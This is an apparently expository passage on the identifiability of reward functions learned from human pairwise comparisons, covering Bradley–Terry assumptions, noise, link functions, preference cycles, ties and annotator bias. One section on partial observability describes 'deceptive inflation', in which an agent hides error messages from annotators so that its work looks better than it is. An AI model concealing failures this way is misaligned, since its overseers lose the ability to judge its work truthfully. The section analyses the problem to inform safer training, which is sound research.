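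Knowing only the order of the rewards is not enough to choose the best action when chance affects the outcome. Suppose an assistant can either give response B or run a web search that leads to response A 60% of the time and to response C otherwise. If the rewards for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 0, searching has an expected reward of 2.4, which is better than B. If they are 4, 3.9 and −50, searching has an expected reward of −17.6, which is far worse than B. Both sets of rewards rank the responses in the same order, so a perfectly accurate annotator who only compares pairs of finished responses would give the same answers in both cases, and the developer could not tell from them whether the assistant should search.

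The annotator could supply the missing information by comparing gambles. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, B's reward lies halfway between those of A and C. Skalse and colleagues show that such preferences determine the total rewards up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had established this for utilities in general in the 1940s. The method doesn't require people to make mistakes, but they would have to judge gambles consistently.

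In the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator's unreliability also sets the unit of reward. A reward gap of 1 means annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. If they became more careful, so that A beat B 98.2% of the time instead of 88%, the inferred gap would double from 2 to 4 although the responses had not changed. A developer who kept the same β would then train a model that departs further from the reference model. The developer cannot tell from these choices alone whether the larger gap reflects a stronger preference or a more careful annotator.

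When the gap between two responses is large, mistakes are too rare to be useful for estimating it. In 200 comparisons of A with C, C wins only three or four times on average, and the estimated gap is typically off by about 0.53. If annotators instead compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, the typical error for the same gap is about 0.44. Han and colleagues describe such errors by treating the comparison graph as an electrical network. A link conducts better when it has more comparisons and when their results are less predictable, and the squared error in the estimated gap between two responses corresponds to the resistance between them. The two links through B together have less resistance than the direct link from A to C, so the estimate is more accurate.

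As with demonstrations, these results hold only if people err in the assumed way. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues also assume that annotators judge every pair often enough to determine its exact choice probability, which a single recorded choice cannot do.

### When the added constant matters

The constant makes no difference to ordinary training or to picking the best of several responses to one prompt. Comparing two language models' average scores on the same prompts is also safe, because each prompt's constant appears in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But comparing a model's average score on last month's prompts with its average on this month's is unsafe, because the average could rise just because the new prompts have larger constants.

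A trained reward model still adds some constant to the rewards for each prompt. Liu and colleagues show why this constant means little, using a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The comparisons determine only the weights, or combinations of weights, that affect the difference between two responses' rewards. A feature such as "the prompt is about medicine" is the same for both responses, so its contribution cancels. The data therefore don't determine its weight, which depends on the network's starting point and the details of training.

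Thresholds and non-linear transformations of the reward both depend directly on the constant. One such transformation is log σ(r), which flattens high rewards. The table shows three equivalent sets of rewards, again with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities.

| Rewards of A, B and C | Responses with a reward above 1 | Policy trained on r | Policy trained on log σ(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | A and B | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 41.6%, 37.3%, 21.2% |
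| 104, 102, 100 | all three | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 0, −2, −4 | none | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 78.5%, 18.7%, 2.8% |

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this transformation because training on raw rewards keeps encouraging improvements that people would barely notice. If two responses would beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw rewards with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed rewards, the factor is only 1.01.

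Wang and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting the reward of a reference response before transforming. With B as the reference, all three sets of rewards in the table become 2, 0 and −2, and all give the same policy of 58.7%, 33.3% and 7.9%. The transformed reward is then the logarithm of the probability that an annotator would prefer the response to B. But the preference data do not determine which reference to use, and a different reference would produce a different model. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards.

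Combining several reward models can also make the constant matter. Adding their rewards causes no problem, because the constants add up to a single constant for each prompt. But the constants can change which response wins if we use each response's lowest score, a cautious rule meant to prevent one model's error from deciding the result. Suppose one reward model gives responses A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0, and another gives them 1, 2 and 0. The lowest scores are 1, 2 and 0, so B wins. Adding 10 to all of the second model's scores leaves its fit unchanged, but the lowest scores become 4, 2 and 0, so A wins.

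Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, make this point about both the minimum and the median. To fix the problem, they add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. If annotators compare all pairs of A, B and C equally often, the penalty selects rewards of 2, 0 and −2. This makes reward models trained on the same pairs comparable, as combining them requires, but rewards still can't be compared across prompts. Three terrible responses to another prompt, with true rewards of −10, −12 and −14, would also receive 2, 0 and −2.

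Wang and colleagues also use their transformation to combine rewards. If one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other, their raw rewards have the same sum. The sum of the transformed rewards is higher for the first response, because its chance of being good on both properties is 81%, compared with about 45% for the second. This calculation assumes that the two judgments are independent given the prompt and response.

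### Comparing answers to different prompts

Comparisons across prompts would let a developer estimate how the constants differ. An annotator would see two prompts, each with a response, and choose the response that answers its own prompt better. This would link two parts of the comparison graph that were separate. In the earlier example, the responses to the second prompt have rewards of 1, −1 and −3. The reward of A is 3 points higher than the best of these, so annotators comparing the two would choose A 95% of the time. From the log-odds, the developer could infer that each response to the second prompt is 3 points worse than its counterpart, which can't be learned from comparisons within the two prompts.

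With unlimited data and a connected graph for each of 1,000 prompts, 999 well-placed links between prompts would leave only one constant undetermined for the whole dataset. This is also what remains undetermined in Skalse and colleagues' theorem about whole sequences.

The method assumes that people judge answers to different questions on a common scale, and that they make the same kinds of mistakes as when they compare answers to a single prompt. It is unclear what it means for a poem to be better than a correct tax calculation. Annotators might choose the answer to the more important question, or they might judge each answer against the best one they can imagine for its prompt. In the second case, a mediocre answer to a hard question could beat a good answer to an easy one. The inferred constants would then measure achievement relative to difficulty, so a developer could not rely on them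 to find prompts where users get poor answers.

Setting a threshold for acceptable responses requires more than comparisons, because even a fully connected dataset leaves the reward's zero point free. Annotators could supply the missing information by judging responses one at a time as acceptable or unacceptable. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such labels do not have a free constant. If the probability of "acceptable" is the logistic function of the reward, a reward of 0 means that annotators are evenly split, and a reward of 2 means that 88% of judgments are favourable. Using a standard refusal as the zero point for every prompt would take less work, but it would treat a refusal as equally good everywhere. A refusal may be the best available answer to a request to help make a weapon, but it is close to the worst answer to a request to explain photosynthesis.

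## What if the rule that turns rewards into choices is unknown or wrong?

Every reward gap in the previous section came from inverting the logistic function. The logistic function is one *link function*, a curve that turns a reward gap into a choice probability. By using it, the Bradley–Terry model assumes the shape of the curve and the amount of noise in people's judgments.

Take the noise first. If q is the size of the random disturbance in how an annotator perceives each reward, then

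P(A chosen over B) = σ([r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / q)

The standard model sets the noise scale, q, to 1. Doubling both the rewards and q leaves every choice probability unchanged; for example, σ(4/2) = σ(2/1). The scale of an inferred reward therefore comes from this convention and not from the data.

Not knowing the noise level in people's choices does little harm if it is the same everywhere. The KL-regularised policy depends on the reward only through its ratio to β, so a developer who chooses β by testing the finished model also corrects for the reward's unknown scale.

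### Noise that differs between prompts

Annotators judge some prompts more reliably than others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let q depend on the prompt and point out that choices then identify only the reward gap divided by the noise. Multiplying a prompt's rewards and its noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Because that number can differ from prompt to prompt, no single β can correct for it.

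Suppose one prompt has two answers that differ only in a typo, and another has two answers that differ in the dose of a medicine. Everyone sees the typo, which matters little, but few annotators can judge the dose, which matters a great deal. In the table, β is 1 and the reference model gives the two answers to each prompt equal probability.

| | True gap | Noise | Better answer chosen | Inferred gap | Worse answer after training on inferred reward | Worse answer after training on true reward |
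|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 1 | 0.25 | 98% | 4 | 2% | 27% |
| Dose | 8 | 16 | 62% | 0.5 | 38% | 0.03% |

The true gap for the dose is eight times the gap for the typo, but the inferred gap is one eighth as large. Training on the inferred reward almost eliminates typos but leaves the wrong dose in more than a third of answers. The penalty for departing from the reference model is effectively β × q, so the model changes least on the prompts that annotators find hardest to judge.

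The ranking within each prompt is still correct, so a system that only picks the better of two answers would work well. Comparisons across prompts are less reliable. When a developer compares two models' average scores on the same prompts, added constants cancel, but differences in noise do not. A model that fixed the typo would gain 4 points, while one that fixed the dose would gain 0.5.

Khorasani and colleagues try to learn a scale for each prompt. They train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and then fit a small network that uses the prompt's features to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2. On 800 prompts, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the learned scale beat an otherwise identical model trained with a constant scale 57.7% of the time, as judged by a reward model. This supports the method as a training technique, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that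 the learned scale measures the annotators' noise. They also prove that, without a correction for length, the fitted scale can be larger for a prompt just because its responses vary more in length.

### Can the data reveal the link function?

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the assumption that choices depend only on the reward gap, but allows the link function to be any increasing curve, not just the logistic, as long as it is the same for every comparison. Without a known curve, choice rates of 88% and 75% show by themselves only that the first gap is larger, not by how much.

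Comparing three responses to the same prompt recovers much more information about their rewards. In the running example, annotators choose A over B 88% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If a single increasing curve converts reward gaps into these rates, the two gaps must be equal, whatever the curve's shape, so B's reward lies exactly halfway between A's and C's. This rules out rewards of 4, 3.9 and −50 for A, B and C without assuming that the curve is logistic. Rewards of 40, 20 and 0 remain possible because they fit equally well with a flatter curve.

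Few real triples contain two equal gaps, so Kallus needs a more general argument. Suppose a candidate reward fits all the choice rates perfectly, using some link function of its own. Both link functions increase, so the candidate gaps and the true gaps must put the pairs in the same order. Each true gap therefore equals m(candidate gap), where m is an increasing function that describes how the candidate distorts the truth. Let the candidate gaps be u between A and B and v between B and C, which makes the gap between A and C equal to u + v. The true gaps have to add up too:

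m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v)

This equation allows only one kind of distortion, multiplying every gap by the same positive number. If m cubed each gap, for example, candidate gaps of 2, 2 and 4 would correspond to true gaps of 8, 8 and 64, but 8 + 8 is 16. Setting v equal to u gives m(2u) = 2m(u), and similar substitutions give m(3u) = 3m(u) and m(u/2) = m(u)/2. So m lies on a straight line through zero at every fractional multiple of u. These points are arbitrarily close together and m is increasing, so it must stay on the line between them too.

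One triple of responses is not enough to determine the shape of the link function. Gaps of 2, 2 and 4 show that m(4) = 2m(2), which many nonlinear functions satisfy. Kallus requires that, for every possible gap u and every small gap v, some prompt has three responses with gaps of u, v and u + v, and that annotators could be asked to compare all three pairs. The triples can belong to different prompts because the same link function applies to all of them. The data then determine the reward up to one positive factor and a constant for each prompt. To handle the unknown factor, Kallus fixes in advance how far the policy may move from the reference model on average, then sets β to match.

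When a prompt has only one pair of responses, there are no reward gaps to add. If annotators choose the better response 73% of the time on one prompt and 88% on another, the gaps could be 1 and 2 under one link function and 1 and 10 under another. Swapping the order of the two responses shows only that m(−u) = −m(u). In practice, prompts usually have just one pair. Khorasani and colleagues found only one distinct pair for 6,764 of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 prompts and 22,112 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts in their training data, which came from these two public collections of human preferences. A neural network can still connect different prompts, but the connection then depends on its built-in assumptions about which prompts are alike, rather than on comparisons with a third response.

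The argument also fails if the noise can differ from pair to pair, because equal choice rates no longer imply equal reward gaps. Kallus concludes that one can then learn little beyond which response in each pair is better. If the noise differs only between prompts, one could still recover the ratios between reward gaps within a prompt that has many responses, but each prompt would have its own unknown scale.

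### How much does a wrong link function matter?

Kallus develops three training methods that don't assume a link function. The first finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy. The second estimates the curve by smoothing recorded choices across pairs with similar implied gaps. The third compares pairs with each other and trains the policy to give larger implied gaps to pairs in which the first response won than to those in which it lost.

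To test them, Kallus simulated choices using the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right by a distance s. At s = 0, the average is an ordinary logistic curve. At the largest shift, 1.5, it is almost flat in the middle, so a reward gap of 1 produces a choice rate of 56% and a gap of 2 produces 94%. A developer who assumed a logistic curve would convert these rates into gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, making the second more than eleven times the first instead of twice as large. The developer could detect the error by comparing three responses with true gaps of 1, 1 and 2, because the two smaller estimates should add up to the largest but total only 0.48.

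The first experiment used ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times. DPO did well at s = 0 but got worse as the shift grew. The third method also got worse, because its practical version replaces the exact ranking objective with a logistic approximation. The first method did less well overall but hardly changed with the shift, and the second was best throughout. Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated choices for 5,000 prompts with two responses each. DPO again got worse and the other methods held up better, although the two that estimate a curve were unstable. Because there were only four repetitions, Kallus recommends reading this result qualitatively. Both experiments show that a wrong link function can damage a model, but they cannot show how far real annotators depart from the logistic curve, because a program made all the choices.

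### What do comparisons record without any model?

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what the data contain before assuming a reward. For each prompt and each pair of responses that annotators compared, unlimited data give the share of comparisons that each response won. The data don't give these rates for other pairs.

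A Bradley–Terry reward can represent the table only if each response can be given a positive strength so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two strengths. The odds for A over C must therefore equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. In the running example, the odds are 7.39 to 1 for both A over B and B over C, and 7.39 × 7.39 gives the 54.6 to 1 for A over C. If annotators instead chose A over C 90% of the time, the odds would be only 9 to 1, and no Bradley–Terry reward would fit even though everyone agreed on the order. A different link function that levels off near 90% could fit those rates.

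Pukdee and colleagues also describe a process that always produces data of the right form. For each prompt, it draws the chosen and rejected responses independently from two distributions. The reward is then

r(x, y) = log [probability of y as a chosen response / probability of y as a rejected response]

Conversely, for any table that the Bradley–Terry model can represent, some process of this kind would produce the same choice rates. Developers sometimes build datasets in roughly this way, treating a strong model's responses as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. The Bradley–Terry model fits such data perfectly, although nobody expressed a preference. A phrase that the strong model writes four times as often as the weak one gets a reward of log 4, or 1.39, whether or not anyone likes it. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the reward reflects a human preference. Pukdee and colleagues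 warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit at all when someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then far from independent.

### When preferences go round in a circle

Some choice rates can't be explained by any reward function, whichever link function is used. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, in which annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these rates implies a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps lead from A back to A, so they must add up to zero, but they add up to about 2.08. Changing the link function doesn't help, because any increasing link function that gives equal rewards a 50% chance would require A to have a higher reward than B, B than C,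 and C than A. Pooling different people's choices can create such cycles even if every annotator has a consistent reward.

A reward model trained on this data still assigns each response a number. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true choice rates and the predicted ones, weighted by how often annotators compared each pair. Training therefore finds the table of choice rates closest to the true one among those that some reward can produce under the Bradley–Terry model. This table is called the *projection* of the true table onto the model. Which table is closest depends on the weights.

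If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward. If they instead compare A with B and B with C ten times as often as C with A, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.03, 0.52 and 0. The model then predicts that people would choose A over C 74% of the time, when they actually do so 33% of the time. If A and B were the rarely compared pair, B would have the highest reward, and if B and C were, C would. People's preferences are the same in all these cases, so which response the language model learns to favour depends on how often the developer has each pair compared.

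More data does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences with the same projection, but only one set fitted the Bradley–Terry model. As they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the inferred reward approached the projection in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fitted the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for those that did not.

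One alternative is to stop assigning each response a single score. A general preference model takes two responses together and predicts the choice rate directly, so it can represent the cycle exactly. Developers then need another way to decide what the language model should write. Nash learning from human feedback, a game-theoretic method introduced by Munos and colleagues, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A policy that always writes A fails this test because it loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always writes C. A policy that writes each response a third of the time passes because it wins half its comparisons against any opponent. Unlike the projection, this solution depends only on the choice rates and not on how often annotators compared each pair. However, it no longer provides a score for how good a response is, which a developer may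 want for setting thresholds or comparing prompts.

Dong and colleagues also split a reward model's loss above the minimum into two parts. The first arises because different responses can look identical in terms of the model's features, and the second because no reward fits the preferences between responses that the features do distinguish. Richer features reduce the first part but can expose more preference cycles and increase the second. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations, the total was often lowest for features of intermediate detail.

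Richer features are less clearly harmful. In the cycle, the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison whether the features distinguish all three responses or cannot tell A from C. The loss is all in the second part in the first case, and all in the first part in the other. A model with richer features can always leave the extra detail unused, so its lowest attainable loss cannot be higher. A rise in the total must therefore come from limits on the rewards, limited data or imperfect fitting.

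### Which comparisons are most useful?

Even if a Bradley–Terry reward exists, it can be learned much faster from some sets of comparisons than from others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that affect how accurately a reward model ranks new pairs. The first is the *margin*, the size of the true reward gap, because a larger gap takes a larger estimation error to reverse. The second is *connectivity*, which extends the idea of a connected comparison graph to neural networks. For any two candidate rewards, one can divide how much they disagree about the gaps in the compared pairs by how much they disagree about the responses that matter to the developer. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. If it is near zero, some two rewards are almost indistinguishable in the data but differ greatly in use.

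For a simple list of responses, connectivity corresponds to a standard measure of how well connected a graph is. Spreading a fixed number of comparisons evenly over all three pairs of A, B and C gives twice the connectivity of comparing only A with B and B with C. In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that connectivity was low when the rejected responses were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but increasing connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

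They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. All four used the same features from Llama-3.1-8B and were tested on the same general instructions from UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
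| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good performance needs both large margins and high connectivity. SHP has the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, and its accuracy is indeed higher than that of the first two datasets, which concentrate on safety. But four datasets are few, and accuracy is slightly higher for PKU-SafeRLHF than for HH-RLHF, even though PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity and slightly smaller margins. Accuracy here also measures only whether the model ranks a pair correctly. Large gaps make ranking easier but make the size of the gap harder to estimate.

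### Do ties and graded judgments reveal size?

Many annotators would call two similar responses equally good if the form allowed it. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry model from 1967 that includes this option. An annotator prefers A only if it seems better by more than a threshold c:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − c)

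The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's and the threshold is 1, annotators prefer A 73% of the time, prefer B 5% of the time and report a tie the other 22%.

Most datasets force annotators to choose. If they break ties at random, they choose A 84% of the time, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model infers a gap of 1.67 instead of 2. Smaller gaps shrink proportionally more, with 0.5 becoming 0.40 and 4 becoming 3.58. The forced-choice rate is the average of σ(gap − 1) and σ(gap + 1), two shifted logistic curves like those in Kallus's simulations. Forcing a choice is therefore one ordinary way that the assumed link function can be wrong. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose correcting the loss for this bias or recording ties. They had to use language models to label ties in their experiments because few human datasets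 include them.

A threshold could also help separate reward from noise. Suppose annotators call A "much better" when it seems at least 2 points better than B. Khorasani and colleagues show that the result depends on whether people fix this threshold in units of reward or in units of their own noise.

| Gap and noise | A chosen over B | "Much better", threshold of 2 reward units | "Much better", threshold of 2 noise units |
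|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 2, noise 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap 4, noise 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

If people choose "much better" whenever the reward gap exceeds a fixed threshold, the share of "much better" labels distinguishes two situations that plain choices cannot. If they use "much better" to mean that they are sure, the labels add nothing about the size of the gap. Even a threshold in reward units helps only if it stays the same from prompt to prompt, because a threshold that grew with the noise would make the two situations indistinguishable again.

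Khorasani and colleagues checked whether strength labels in HelpSteer3 carry any information. They set aside one annotator's judgment of each pair, kept the cases in which the others agreed on the better response, and measured how often that annotator agreed with them. Agreement was 96.4% when the others reported a weak preference and 100% when they reported a moderate or strong one. The labels are therefore informative, but this result is compatible with both columns of "much better" rates in the table. A stronger label could reflect a larger reward gap or an easier judgment. The check also doesn't show that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better".

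Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the labels a different meaning. They treat "slightly better" as an estimate that 75% of the population would prefer the response, and suggest telling annotators so. They assume that the labels average out to the true choice rate. If 88% of people prefer A to B, about 52% of annotators should answer "better" (counted as 100%) and 48% "slightly better". These average to 88%, from which the logistic curve gives the correct gap of 2. But if everyone finds A modestly better and says "slightly better", the average is 75% and the inferred gap falls to 1.10. If everyone says "better", the average is 100%, which no finite gap fits.

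Even when the assumption holds, these labels do not resolve the questions about noise and the link function. A label that reports how many people would prefer A is a choice rate, and turning it into a reward gap still requires a link function. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that every grading scale that satisfies the assumption leads to the same expected loss as plain choices, and so to the same reward with unlimited data. Finer scales do reduce estimation error, and reward models trained on them were more accurate in their experiments, which is a good reason to keep the grades. Developers often discard them. The Llama team collected four grades for Llama 3, merged the top two and dropped the rest.

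## Can a systematic human error be told apart from a preference?

Random mistakes can help a developer because their frequency reveals the size of the reward gaps, but a systematic mistake can produce the same data as a real preference. Suppose annotators choose A over B 88% of the time, and A has a more confident tone. They may value A 2 points more than B, or they may value the two equally but overrate A by 2 points because of its tone. If the tone adds the same 2 points to A in every comparison, both explanations predict the same choices.

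| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards if there is no bias | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| True rewards if tone adds 2 points to A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Inferred rewards in both cases | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Even unlimited comparisons of these responses determine only the sum of reward and bias. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, training on the inferred rewards produces a model that writes A 86.7% of the time and B 11.7%. If tone explains the difference between A's and B's inferred rewards, the model should write each 46.8% of the time.

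### Why simplicity does not pick out the true reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains both the person's biases and their good sense. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. If the planner can be anything, every reward fits every behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

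In an extreme case, a perfect maximiser of the rewards 4, 2 and 0 always writes A, and so does a perfect minimiser of −4, −2 and 0. Watching them answer more prompts would not distinguish them, because the best response under one set of rewards is always the worst under its negative. Noisy comparisons would not distinguish them either. Someone with the negative rewards who usually picks the response they like less would choose A over B with probability σ(2), the same 88% as someone with the original rewards who usually picks the response they like more. A developer who accepted the negative rewards and trained on them with β = 1 would get a model that writes C 86.7% of the time.

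Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do, including every slip.

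A realistic account has to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally, and their proofs assume a programming language that can express operations like negation briefly. The conclusion is still hard to avoid, since favoring short explanations gives no reason to choose a reward over its negative.

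### Which assumptions would break the tie?

A developer can rule out the implausible possibility that annotators choose what they like least by assuming that people choose the better response more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because observation alone cannot establish them, and they hope that a few modest ones plus enough data will suffice. The Bradley–Terry model is a much stronger normative assumption, since it treats every consistent tendency in people's choices as part of the reward.

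In the example, the modest assumption excludes the reversed rewards and any tone bias so large that annotators usually choose A when B is better. It still allows both explanations in the table and every explanation between them.

To measure the effect of tone, the developer could rewrite A in a neutral tone without changing its content and ask annotators to compare the two versions. If they choose the confident version 88% of the time, tone adds 2 points. This shows how much tone affects choices, but not whether the effect is an error, because some users may want a confident answer. Asking annotators which of their choices were mistakes only partly helps. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people changed their minds about which answer was rational, and in which question order changed how people assessed their own values.

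The evidence is stronger on questions with known answers, where a developer can count how often annotators prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth. If annotators want the truth, those choices are errors. Correcting for such errors on questions whose answers nobody can check also requires assuming that tone has the same effect there. People might well rely more on tone when they have no other evidence, so the correction is least certain on these questions, which are also the ones where a learned reward is most needed.

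Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour and met significant practical difficulties. They also report that Chan and colleagues (2021) confirmed in experiments that a better model of the person reduces the error in the inferred reward.

### Annotators who see only part of the work

Some systematic errors arise because annotators do not see everything the model did. Lang and colleagues assume that annotators form a belief about what happened and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the reward they expect under that belief. A developer who ignores the annotators' limited view infers how good the work looks to them, and trains the model to produce work that looks good.

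In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software and can silence error messages, which keeps them out of the log that annotators read. In a simplified version, an attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4 points, a failure 0, and skipping the installation 1. Silencing errors subtracts 1 point whether or not the attempt succeeds, because it makes later faults harder to trace.

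When a log contains no message about the installation, annotators think there is a 90% chance that the agent skipped it and a 10% chance that it silenced a failure. They therefore value the log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent silenced errors. Annotators think there is a 10% chance that it did, so they value this log at 3.9.

| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as it looks to annotators |
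|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tries, and lets errors appear | 2 | 1.95 |
| Tries, and silences errors | 1 | 2.35 |

Training favours hiding errors, although showing them is better. This depends on how suspicious the annotators are. If they thought an empty log was more likely to mean a hidden failure than a skipped installation, they would value it less than a visible error, and reporting errors honestly would look best to them.

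Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent gains apparent reward by making annotators overestimate its work. They contrast it with *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real reward so that annotators will not underestimate its work. For instance, it might print a long log that users dislike, because annotators would take silence to mean it had done nothing.

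They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong when the same events always produce the same log and the developer has unlimited comparisons. A policy that appears best but isn't must show at least one of the two faults relative to a policy that is best but doesn't appear to be. The problem disappears if annotators know exactly how the agent behaves and draw perfect conclusions from that knowledge, but they would then have little need for the log.

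Knowing the annotators' beliefs does not always solve the problem. In the example, a developer who knows these beliefs can work out that a 90% chance of an ordinary success and a 10% chance of a success with silenced errors have an average reward of 3.9. Rewards of 4 for the ordinary success and 3 for the one with silenced errors fit this average, but so do rewards of 2 and 21. With the second pair, silencing errors has an average reward of 10, compared with 1 for letting them appear, so the trained model would still silence them. In general, the data fit equally well after any change to the reward that averages to zero under every belief the annotators form.

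Lang and colleagues tested a method that accounts for these beliefs in four simulated cases where ordinary training failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck, because the data did not fully determine the reward. They also prove that when the data do determine the reward, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

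People rarely form beliefs about entire sequences of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about features instead, such as whether the agent installed the software or silenced errors. The reward is then the sum of each feature's value times its strength. In an early simulation they cite, evaluators watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can treat their approval as evidence in favour of grasping, not of hovering in front of the ball.

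Features can remove the ambiguity in the installation example. Suppose annotators also see one successful run whose log includes the command that silences errors. They value it at 3, which is 0.9 less than the ordinary success log. Since they already gave silencing a 10% chance in the ordinary log, this difference is only 90% of the penalty for silencing, so the full penalty is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. If the penalty is the same in failures, the developer can also work out the separate values of a silenced failure and a skipped installation, even though annotators only see a log that could mean either.

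Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when it leaves no ambiguity in this way. They also prove that a complete model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can, which is useful because nobody has a list of the features people use. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of language models, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

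### Do people judge results or decisions?

Annotators who see everything may still judge something other than what the learning method assumes. When people compare *segments*, short stretches of behaviour, developers usually assume that they compare *partial return*, the total reward collected during each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare *regret*, how far each segment falls short of the best available behaviour. When chance plays no part,

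regret = best total from the start − (reward collected + best total from the end)

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and is five steps from its destination. One segment takes it two steps closer and another takes it two steps further away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people choose the first. From such choices, a developer who assumed partial return would wrongly conclude that steps towards the destination earn more reward than steps away from it.

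Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret identify the optimal policies. The proof assumes that people compare all pairs of segments of a given length, choose the one with less regret more than half the time, and split evenly when regret is equal. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal. The proof holds even if people always choose the segment with less regret. But such choices do not show how much the segments differ in regret, which affects the KL-regularised policy, so the result does not guarantee the right one.

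Partial return does not always identify even the optimal policies. If people never err, their choices show only how they rank the outcomes, which is not enough to decide whether a gamble is worth taking. If tasks vary in length but all segments are equally long, adding 2 points to every step leaves all the choices unchanged. But it turns the van's loss of 1 point per step into a gain, so the best policy becomes never to arrive. Comparisons of single steps also show nothing about how much people discount later rewards.

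The partial return and regret models predict the same preferences between complete responses to the same prompt. Their predictions can differ for unfinished responses and for excerpts from an agent's work.

To test whether regret or partial return better describes people's choices, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game with known payoffs and asked them to compare segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. Regret fits better, but both models leave much of the behaviour unexplained. The test also required knowing the reward. In ordinary preference data, where the reward is unknown, a poor fit could mean that either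 the choice model or the reward is wrong.

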